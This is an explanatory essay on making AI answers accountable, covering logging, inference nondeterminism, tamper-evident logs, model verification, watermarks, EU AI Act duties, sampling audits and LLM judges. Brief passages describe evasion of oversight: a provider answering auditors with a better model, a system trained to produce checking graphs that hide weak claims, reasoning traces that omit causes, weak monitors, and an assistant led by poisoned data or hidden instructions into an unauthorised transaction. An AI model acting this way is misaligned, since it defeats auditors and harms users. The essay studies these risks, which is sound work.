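| The sampling settings and random seed | Was this an unlucky draw, or would most customers have got the same answer? |
| The retrieved pages, as they stood then | Did the help page still give 30 days when the assistant read it? |
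| Tool calls and their results | Did the assistant look up the order, or only write that it had? |
| The output, word for word | What did the assistant promise? |
| The time | Had the policy already changed? |

The seed is the number from which the software generates its random draws, so anyone who has it can repeat them.

A link to the help page isn't enough, because the shop may have edited the page since. Searching again may not help either. Sielinski (*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, 2026) asked three AI search services the same questions about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins every day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The services cited different sources from one run to the next, although the cited pages had mostly not changed.

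### Why running the model again may not help

Asking the model again is a poor substitute for a record, because sampling is random and models and search indexes change. The answer can differ even when someone has controlled for this by saving the seed, the weights and the documents, and has set the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token.

The remaining cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an example with three numbers:

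(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding removes the 0.1 because it is so small relative to 10²⁰. The company also took eight numbers that should cancel out exactly, added them in thousands of random orders, and got 102 different totals.

A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, contains many processors that finish their work at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main reason the order varies, although many engineers had assumed it was. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical results every time.

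A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how it splits up the sums. The number of other people using the service at that moment can therefore change the rounding in one person's answer. In one test, the company calculated the same row of numbers alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048. One result, a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million each, changed by 1,669.

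Most rounding differences have no visible effect. But if the model gives "30" and "14" almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one it outputs, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can noticeably change a model's answers. Models that write out long reasoning are the most affected, because an early difference can grow over more text.

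### What reproducible answers cost

To remedy this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made the answers repeatable but slower. In one test, described in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, they took 42 seconds instead of 26. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

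The slowdown can affect people who didn't ask for a repeatable answer. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. The whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and its speed fell by 56 per cent to about 415 tokens a second. *CoRun* (2026) found that a single matrix multiplication could take up to 36 times as long. It proposes padding batches to standard shapes so that the faster calculations still add numbers in a consistent order.

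Existing deterministic modes are also not always deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if, with a fixed model and setup, the same prompt and random seed always give bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM. Most configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B every configuration failed some comparisons in each kind of test. When the software split a prompt into pieces of different sizes, one vLLM configuration matched in none of 90 comparisons. A mismatch in the scores may not change any words, but it rules out an exact check.

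Qin and colleagues built their own system and proved mathematically, under stated assumptions, that it meets their definition. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than both rivals' ordinary modes. The guarantee holds only while someone keeps the same weights, software and type of hardware. Repeatable answers can also be wrong, since a deterministic assistant could wrongly promise every customer 30 days. For the refund dispute, saving the original answer costs much less than making it repeatable.

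### Showing that nobody altered the log

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing even one letter gives a completely different code. In a chained log, the software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it. A toy version shows how this exposes changes. Let the entries be 12, 35 and 20, and let each code be the last two digits of seven times the previous code plus the new entry. Starting from 0, the codes are 12, 19 and 53. If someone later changes the first entry to 13, the codes become 13, 26 and 02, so the last one no longer matches. In this toy version it is easy to find different entries that give the same code, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with the hash functions that real logs use.

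A chain is useful only if an outsider has a copy of a recent code. Otherwise the shop could rewrite the whole log and recalculate every code. If the shop sends the latest code to an auditor each night, the auditor can detect any later change to that day's entries. The auditor still has to trust that the shop recorded the entries honestly and completely in the first place.

A digital signature gives the customer evidence that doesn't depend on the shop's log. The shop signs each answer, along with the question and the time, using a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A customer who saved a signed promise of 30 days can then prove that it came from the holder of the key. The court must still trust that nobody stole the key and that the shop's clock was right. The signature doesn't prove that a model wrote the promise, because an employee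 could have typed and signed it.

### Showing which model ran

A company that pays for answers from a large model may want proof that the provider did not run a cheaper one. One option is secure hardware, in which the chip calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded onto it, then signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The signature shows that a genuine chip loaded those exact files. The customer no longer has to rely on the provider's word, but must trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

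*Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) surveys several other approaches. Slalom (2019) uses trusted hardware to check work done on a faster, untrusted processor. SafetyNets (2017) produces a mathematical proof that another computer ran a neural network correctly, so the customer doesn't have to trust the computer's owner or the chip maker. For a large language model, however, producing a full proof generally takes far more computing than producing the answer.

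Rerunning the calculation is usually more practical. A checker feeds the prompt and the saved answer together into a trusted copy of the model. This is much faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once, but it also changes the rounding. When Qin and colleagues compared generating an answer with processing it afterward, one of SGLang's deterministic configurations gave identical scores for Llama in only 3 of 384 cases. A useful check therefore has to allow for small differences.

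TOPLOC and DiFR are two methods for checking later which model produced an answer. With TOPLOC, the provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations while it writes the answer. The checker recalculates the activations and tests whether they are close enough to the fingerprint. With DiFR, the provider and the checker use the same random seed, so an honest provider should almost always pick the token that the checker's copy of the model would pick. A provider running a different or simplified model would disagree more often. SVIP, another method in Belay's survey, uses the model's internal numbers as evidence of its identity, as TOPLOC does.

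A match makes it likely that the claimed model produced the text from that prompt. Whoever runs the check must be trusted and have the model's weights. Anyone can run it on an open model, but only the provider or someone it has given access can run it on a closed one.

### Does the log explain the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and logs can include this reasoning. It is reliable evidence of what the model wrote, but not of why it gave the answer. It can leave out something that affected the answer, as the models' own reports often did in tests by Zhou and colleagues, or make the process look tidier than it was.

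The reasoning can still affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input. Researchers can test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. A saved tool call is better evidence of what happened, because ordinary software recorded the search or calculation when it took place.

Two runs can also reach the same answer in different ways, and Belay built an experiment around this in August 2026. Small models received four numbers and had to calculate in two stages. Given 1, 1, 2 and 1, they added the first three numbers to get 4. They then multiplied that by 5, added the last number to get 21, and divided by 16, which left a remainder of 5. The final answer was the remainder after dividing that result by 8, again 5. Belay then ran the same prompt but replaced the sum, 4, with 12. The second stage now gave 13 instead of 5, but the final answer was still 5.

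Trusted software recorded the first-stage value, with a code that would reveal tampering. That value then slightly changed the odds of certain interchangeable words, such as "Here" and "Now", in short reports about the result. A detector identified the right value from the wording alone for both runs in all 128 pairs. It did so again on a second set of 128 pairs that Belay had kept sealed, and for both model designs in the study.

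This shows, though only on a very small scale, that text can carry evidence of the calculation behind it. The two models had about 13,000 and 546,000 weights, and Belay designed them so that every calculation passed through the recorded values. Belay also trained models of a similar size on the answers alone. They got every answer right, but simple tests at 20 places inside one of them could not reliably recover the first-stage value. The method also assumes that nobody has compromised the recording software or the keys. Belay acknowledges that a separate protected record, where someone can store one, would be simpler and stronger than a pattern in the wording.

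### Marks in the text itself

Someone who finds a text online usually has no log to consult. A statistical watermark puts evidence of the text's origin into the choice of words. The best-known kind, which *VOW* builds on, works like this:

1. At each position, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which possible next tokens count as "green", for example half of them.
2. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before picking one.
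3. To test a text later, someone with the key works out which of its tokens are green and counts them.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the count is 130, then

z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

so the count is 4.2 standard deviations above what chance would give. An unmarked text would reach 130 about once in 75,000 times. That is strong evidence for one text, but among a million unmarked texts, about 13 would still reach 130. *VOW* sets a stricter limit of one in 100,000, which 130 green tokens would narrowly miss and 131 would meet. At this setting, its detector found 99.4 per cent of watermarked texts of 200 tokens and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones.

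Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. If a 20-token promise had the same share of green tokens, it would contain 13, but an unmarked sentence of that length contains at least 13 about 13 per cent of the time.

Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, for future Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the key supplies the random numbers that settle each word choice, and that the method does not favour any fixed set of words. The article compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but anyone who knows the digits can later recognise them.

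This watermarking method needs places where several words would do equally well. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the method can't mark that word. Watermarks are therefore weakest in code and in dense factual text, which includes many of the claims that people most need to check.

A positive result means that Claude was probably involved, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, or who the user was. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Another company's model may have written it with a different key or no watermark, or someone may have edited it, which generally weakens these marks. In *VOW*'s tests, paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme.

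Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the key. A company that runs the only detector sees every text people submit and could lie about the results. *VOW* describes a way to avoid both problems. The company first publishes a signed description of the test, which commits it to one key. The owner of a text then sends disguised queries, and the company returns the values needed to identify the green tokens, along with a proof that it used the right key. The owner counts the green tokens, so the company learns little more than the number of queries. The company can refuse to answer, but it can't get a false result accepted. The owner must still trust that the company uses the key only in the system it described, and that the writer did not use the detector's replies to construct a text that would pass.

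For images and some other files, Anthropic attaches signed metadata in an open format called C2PA, which many cameras and editing programs also use. The metadata is separate from the picture, and anyone with suitable software can read it without a secret key. It can give exact details, such as the time and the model version, whereas a watermark gives only a probability. But unlike a watermark, which stays in the words, the metadata is lost when someone copies a paragraph out of a file.

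### Can anyone identify a model from unmarked text?

In general, no one can prove later which system produced an answer. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) treat each model as the set of texts it can produce, and ask whether someone who sees more and more of its output will eventually settle on the right model.

Identifying which model produced a set of texts can fail when there are infinitely many possible models. Suppose one model can write any number of x's in a row, while others can write at most one, at most two, and so on. If the longest text so far has 50 x's, it could have come from the unlimited model or from the one that stops at 50, and some limited model will always fit the texts seen so far. Adding probabilities does not solve this. If the list of models is finite and they differ in which texts they can produce,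 enough examples do identify the right one. Identification can still fail if two models can produce exactly the same texts and differ only in how often they produce each one.

That last case is the closest to real language models, which can produce almost any text with some tiny probability. However, the proof lets the examples arrive in any order, so their frequencies carry no information, whereas in practice they often do. If one model writes "overcast" 60 per cent of the time and another only 40 per cent, a few hundred genuine samples would almost certainly tell them apart. The result therefore doesn't rule out choosing between a few known models when there is plenty of text, and is a better guide to a single message from an unknown source.

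Cebrian and colleagues also estimate that the number of candidate models doubles about every six months, and conclude that comparing a text with all of them is infeasible. But by their estimate, the world's fastest supercomputer could compare a text of 100,000 tokens with every known model in minutes, so the comparison may be feasible for a single important case. The more serious obstacle is that an investigator can't run a model that someone has modified and kept private.

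### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it as artificial. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for smaller companies. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing.

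Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. According to a summary by the law firm PLMJ, *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the code asks for at least two kinds of mark on most content but only one on plain text, which can't carry metadata. Logging counts only as a supplement, and naming the model and its version is optional. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because marking could harm the quality of very short texts. Most answers about refunds would be shorter than that.

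The separate duty to keep logs has not started and covers only "high-risk" systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

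High-risk systems must automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not mention prompts, answers or model versions. A shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop could comply with this part of the Act without keeping a log.

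Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, require otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems (BAUER GROUP, *Record-Keeping*). A customer who complains after a year may therefore find that the logs have been deleted.

### Full records and privacy

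Keeping everything for longer would put people's privacy at risk. They tell AI services about their illnesses, debts and relationships, and a complete log would expose all of this if it leaked. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, advises companies to log only what the Act's purposes require and to replace names with codes where possible. This protects people but can remove evidence that an investigation needs. Without the child's weight, for example, nobody could tell from a log whether the meropenem dose was wrong.

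Hashes can partly resolve the conflict. The shop could delete each conversation after a few months and keep only its hash, calculated with a random number that it gives to the customer. The random number prevents anyone from recovering a short message by guessing its words. A customer who has kept the conversation and the number can still prove that the text is genuine. But the hash can't restore a conversation that the customer has lost, and it doesn't help an auditor who needs to read thousands of answers.

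## How can an auditor judge millions of answers?

An auditor can't read millions of answers, but can estimate how many are wrong by checking a random sample. The auditor first decides which answers the audit covers, for example everything a service wrote in October, and what counts as an error. Software then picks answers at random, and people check each one against that standard. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) recommends separate audits of the company, the model and each application built on it, because a model's risks depend on where people use it; for example, a model that rarely errs as a shop's refund assistant may err often in a hospital.

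### What a clean sample can rule out

An auditor who checks 300 random answers from a service and finds no errors can state with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of the answers were wrong, the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and a higher error rate would make that chance smaller. In general, if n random checks find no errors, the auditor can say with the same confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks with no errors.

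A sample of 300 answers gives almost the same precision whether it is drawn from a million answers or a billion. If the auditor does find errors, the estimated error rate has both a lower and an upper limit. With 12 errors in 300, the best estimate is 4 per cent, and the 95 per cent range is about 2 to 7 per cent.

These figures hold only if the answers are a random sample of real use. An auditor who makes up 300 questions learns only about those questions, which may be easier or harder than what users ask. Three hundred answers from ten long conversations provide less information than 300 answers from separate conversations, because one early mistake can make the later answers in that conversation wrong too.

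### Rare errors and changing models

A service that gives a million answers a day with an error rate just below 1 per cent could give nearly 10,000 wrong answers a day. That error rate may be fine for restaurant tips, but a few of the wrong answers could be dangerous. If one question in a hundred is about a drug dose, a random sample of 300 answers contains only about three on doses. The auditor can sample those answers separately, but has to know in advance which kinds of answer could do serious harm.

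*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a rare security failure in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after extra training in comparing two secret codes safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, because the time the comparison takes to run can reveal part of the secret. In 2,000 attempts, neither the original model nor the retrained one typically failed. That puts both failure rates at no more than about 0.15 per cent, but doesn't show whether the extra training helped. Confirming that it had took a few hundred thousand attempts.

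Their method, ALE, needs people or software to label only about 1,000 attempts. It compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each token, then pushes the model in the opposite direction from the extra training until failures become common. In the example, 124 of 1,024 attempts then failed. ALE uses the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back to the real model. As an illustration, if each step back divided the rate by five, a 12 per cent rate would fall to about 1 in 58,000 after five and a half steps. Of 41 estimates made with ALE, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method assumes that the trend continues outside the range tested, and it requires token probabilities from both versions, which an outsider testing a closed service usually can't get.

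In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of 900 questions was to draw out harmful instructions. They then extended the trend among the riskiest questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts depend on future questions resembling the tested ones, which is doubtful if attackers keep trying new approaches.

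Every new version of a model makes the old sample less relevant. At five minutes each, 30,000 checks take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person, and the provider may well replace the model before the auditor finishes. Brundage and colleagues suggest every audit finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. They also suggest combining occasional thorough reviews with continuous automatic monitoring.

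### Correcting an LLM judge's mistakes

An LLM judge can grade far more answers than people can, but it also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula from 1978:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

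If sensitivity is 90 per cent, specificity is 95 per cent and the judge flags 12 per cent of answers, the true error rate is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2 per cent

Out of 1,000 answers, about 82 are then wrong, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 correct ones, for a total of 120 flagged answers.

Researchers already use this correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the two comments in each of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 87 per cent and its specificity 97 per cent.

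People have to label some answers themselves to measure sensitivity and specificity, and a small number of labels leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people label 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, and the judge grades 10,000, the estimate of 8.2 per cent is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, according to Lee and colleagues' formula. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from specificity, because most answers are correct, so a slightly higher rate of false alarms adds many flags. Labelling about five correct answers for every wrong one, as their method recommends in this case, reduces the uncertainty to just under four points. But the uncertainty would be about the same if people checked 200 random answers without a judge.

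Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on a benchmark where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. For the same number of human labels, the labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the labels combined with any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to be worth using as a judge. A judge that doesn't improve the estimate can still find particular errors for someone to fix.

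The correction works badly with a weak judge because the denominator gets close to zero. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler also found a case where measuring the judge on one model and reusing the figures for another led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

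A judge that finds no errors may have missed them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the error patterns. If a judge misses four errors in five and flags none of 300 answers, the error rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. Without human checks, the auditor wouldn't know how many errors the judge misses.

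### When the judge makes the same errors

Using two judges helps only if they miss different errors. If each misses 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 10 per cent still get past.

Models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random picks. Some of this agreement may be because certain wrong options are more plausible, to people as well as to models. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated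 the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

Choosing a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the language models it tested repeated nearly all the confident errors made by Jev, a specialised decision model. The researchers could not establish why, but disagreement among the human raters may have contributed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that comparing judges with each other can't expose shared errors that are consistent, because there is no contradiction to find.

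The correction formula can still handle shared errors if people measure the judge's sensitivity on errors the audited model made, because any errors the judge shares with the model then lower the measured sensitivity. If the auditor instead plants artificial errors or borrows the figure from an audit of another model, the sensitivity will probably be too high and the corrected error rate too low. Collecting real errors takes a lot of work. At an error rate of 8.2 per cent, people have to check about 1,200 random answers to find 100 wrong ones, and those checks give the error rate to within about 1.6 percentage points without any judge.

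### How accurate are judges on factual support?

Measurements of how well judges can tell whether a source supports a claim vary widely. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave the same grade as human assessors 56 per cent of the time when the assessors worked from scratch, and 72 per cent when they edited existing judgements. Most disagreements were about partial support. Another person and another model re-examined the disputed cases, and both agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original assessor.

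Newer judges have done better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one human annotator on 90 to 95 per cent of 101 claims, while two people agreed with each other on 88 per cent of a separate set of 49. In Zhang and colleagues' study of clinical guidelines, the judge agreed with one person on 91 per cent of 70 claims and with another on 89 per cent, and the two people agreed with each other on 91 per cent. Whenever the judge disagreed with either person, it was stricter, so both people accepted all 30 claims it had rated fully supported.

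Leung and colleagues' harder test used one report full of planted errors. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. Six models proposed the labels that would count as correct, and a person reviewed them. On support claims where the six disagreed, each model matched the person's final decision only 43 to 67 per cent of the time. The reviewer also saw the labels on which all six agreed, but may have been less likely to notice mistakes in them.

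Human labels are not fully reliable either. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that about 16 per cent of the examples they examined from 14 fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or mislabelled, enough to change how models ranked. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers secretly included claims with known answers, about four fifths of them false or unsupported. The specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of these correctly, fewer than if they had called every claim unsupported.

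In later rounds, the specialists also saw an AI agent's verdict and evidence whenever it disagreed with the current label, and decided which case was stronger. After three such rounds, each with a better agent, they were right on 90.9 per cent of the hidden claims. People and models working together may therefore set a better standard than people alone. But the specialists reviewed the same claims repeatedly, so the figure doesn't show how well they would do on a new report.

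### Spending a limited checking budget

Qian and Ge propose reporting an output's verification cost (the effort of making it checkable, checking it and assessing the checks) alongside its accuracy. They would represent each output as a graph of points joined by links. Some points are claims small enough to check separately, and others are evidence, such as a passage, a log line or a test result. The links show which evidence supports or contradicts each claim, and which claims depend on others. In their example of the invalid mathematics comparison, the claimed gain depends on two scores, and each score is linked to the version of the test that produced it.

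An auditor with such a graph can start with the most important claims and the quickest checks. Suppose an auditor has two hours to check a report of 40 claims, and the report's recommendation depends on 20 of them. The figures in this table are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary points.

| Claims | Number | Chance each is wrong | Harm if wrong | Minutes per check | Expected harm found per minute |
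|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations behind the recommendation | 6 | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cited claims behind the recommendation | 10 | 20% | 20 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Uncited claims behind the recommendation | 4 | 30% | 20 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Background claims with citations | 20 | 20% | 1 | 5 | 0.04 |

Starting from the top, the auditor checks all six calculations, all ten cited claims and three of the four uncited ones, which takes 116 minutes. If every check finds any error present, this catches 64 of the 74 points of expected harm. Checking claims in random order for two hours would catch only about half of the expected harm, though it would probably find slightly more errors, since more than half of the expected errors are in the background claims. An auditor who wants to know the report's overall error rate must also spend some time on random checks, because the 19 claims were not a random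 sample.

An auditor can divide money in a similar way. Huang and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that costs $1.16 per claim and is 83 per cent accurate on their benchmark. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76 per cent. For $20, an auditor could run the cheaper version on all 40 claims and the full version on the ten most important. The benchmark may favour this fact-checker because earlier versions of it helped the specialists revise the labels.

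Qian and Ge's proposal is a research agenda rather than a working system. They warn that the audited system may itself produce the graph of claims and links. Its developer could train it, deliberately or by accident, to produce graphs that look easy to check but leave out the weakest claims. Someone must also compare the graph with the original text, which takes time.

### What auditors can learn from outputs, logs and weights

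Auditors commonly call access to a system's inputs and outputs alone "black-box" access. "White-box" access adds the weights, and "grey-box" access is anything in between. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count logs and retrieved documents as grey-box and training data as white-box. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have corrupted the model's training data or a document it retrieves, or hidden instructions in its input. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be to blame. Three investigators with different access would reach different conclusions:

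| Available evidence | What an investigator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | That the assistant recommends the product, and how often it does so in tests | The cause, and whether the provider has since changed the model |
| Logs, instructions and retrieved documents | Whether a corrupted document or hidden instruction came before the bad advice, and whether the transaction check ran | Whether training had made the model prone to recommend the product |
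| Weights and training data | Whether the training data promoted the product, and whether this probably affected the model | What happened in the firm's own software, unless the firm shares its logs |

An auditor can estimate an ordinary error rate without the weights, but needs a random sample of what users really asked, which usually only the provider or the firm has. An outsider can send test questions, but a provider that recognises the auditor's account could answer them with a better model.

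Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see non-public information. They note that published accounts rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company played down or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also argues for deeper access, including to documents about how a system was developed.

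Developers have commercial reasons to refuse auditors deeper access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition has made AI companies more secretive about their data and model designs. Deeper access can also create security and privacy risks, since someone could steal the model's weights, and the logs contain users' conversations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it avoids some of these risks. Black-box access also gives direct evidence of how the system behaves, because an auditor can query it as often as necessary.

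Secrecy is a strong reason not to hand over copies, but a weaker reason to refuse supervised access. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should keep many details confidential, but suggest letting a few auditors read sensitive material on site under strict non-disclosure agreements. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes a way for auditors to run any test they like on a model without being able to copy its weights. An auditor with this kind of access could use ALE to estimate rare failures, provided the access also covered the earlier version of the model.

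## Can large models be built so that their answers stay traceable?

Even an auditor who has a standard model's weights, logs and training data can only estimate which documents influenced an answer, because training does not preserve the link between documents and answers. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, suggests that developers could design models to keep that link. Silvello also wants models that preserve the connection between each generated token and its sources. Researchers have been building such models since 2019. Each design makes a different part of an answer traceable, and nearly all the tests so far have used small models.

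### Consulting a text store while predicting

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, gave a trained model a store of text to consult before every token. Each entry in the store pairs a context, represented by numbers that the model computes, with the token that came next. To predict a token, the system computes the same kind of numbers for the text so far and finds the entries whose numbers are closest. It then mixes the store's prediction with the model's own:

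p(token) = λ × p_store(token) + (1 − λ) × p_model(token)

Here λ is the weight given to the store. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the text so far is "*The Magic Flute* premiered in". If the store gives "1791" a probability of 0.8 and the model gives it 0.2, the combined probability is (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.75 × 0.2) = 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The store supplied 0.20 of that, or 57 per cent, and anyone can divide this share exactly among the matching entries. No method of tracing a standard model's answers to its training data is as precise.

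Khandelwal and colleagues' system, kNN-LM, lowered the model's perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. However, *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two sets of the model's own internal numbers, without retrieving anything, achieves 55 per cent of the improvement. The weights also determine which entries count as close. An exact share of a probability therefore does not fully explain the answer.

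Searching before every token is slow. RETRO, a 2022 design, instead fetched passages once per chunk of text and fed them into the model's calculations. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) credits it with showing that a model with a large store of passages can match bigger models without one. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes a successor, InstructRetro, that applied the design to a model that follows instructions. A log can record which passages such a model received. But the model blends them with what it learned in training, so nobody can read off how much the passages contributed to an answer, as they can with kNN-LM.

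*Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) classes kNN-LM's store as explicit memory, because it stays the same between uses and the system looks up separate entries in it. Some work after kNN-LM gave up the pointers to gain speed. *MLP Memory* (2025) describes a neural network that learns to imitate a retriever over the whole training set, then helps the model answer without a slow search. The network contains only weights, so an auditor has no entries to read.

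### Training a model to name its sources

A model can also learn to generate the name of a source the same way it generates other text. Galactica, a scientific model from 2022, trained on papers in which special tokens marked each citation. It learned to predict which paper an author would cite at a given point, but the model may have learned the fact from a different document. Huang and Chang note that its citations were sometimes inaccurate and covered only academic work.

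In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier. They wrote 100,000 short documents about invented people and built each identifier from the first letters of the surnames in the document, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on these documents, then on example questions with cited answers. When asked where Lora Johnston works, the model should name her employer and give the identifier of the document that supports the answer.

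The results depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model learned to link it with the whole document and usually could not produce it for a single fact. When it followed every sentence, the model correctly answered 88.8 per cent of questions about documents that the example questions had not covered, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3 per cent of those correct answers. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80 per cent longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Putting the identifier once at the end also worked if the model first recited the rest of the document, but that made every answer longer.

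Real documents were much harder. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles, webpages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, each identified by its title. When they only added the title to each document, 2.4 per cent of a seven-billion-weight model's citations for the scientific papers were right. They then had other models write a large amount of extra training text. Some of it consisted of questions about what a named document said on a topic, and some of questions that needed several documents, with answers citing each one. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6 per cent. Across the four kinds of document, the share was between 24 and 33 per cent, so most citations were still wrong.

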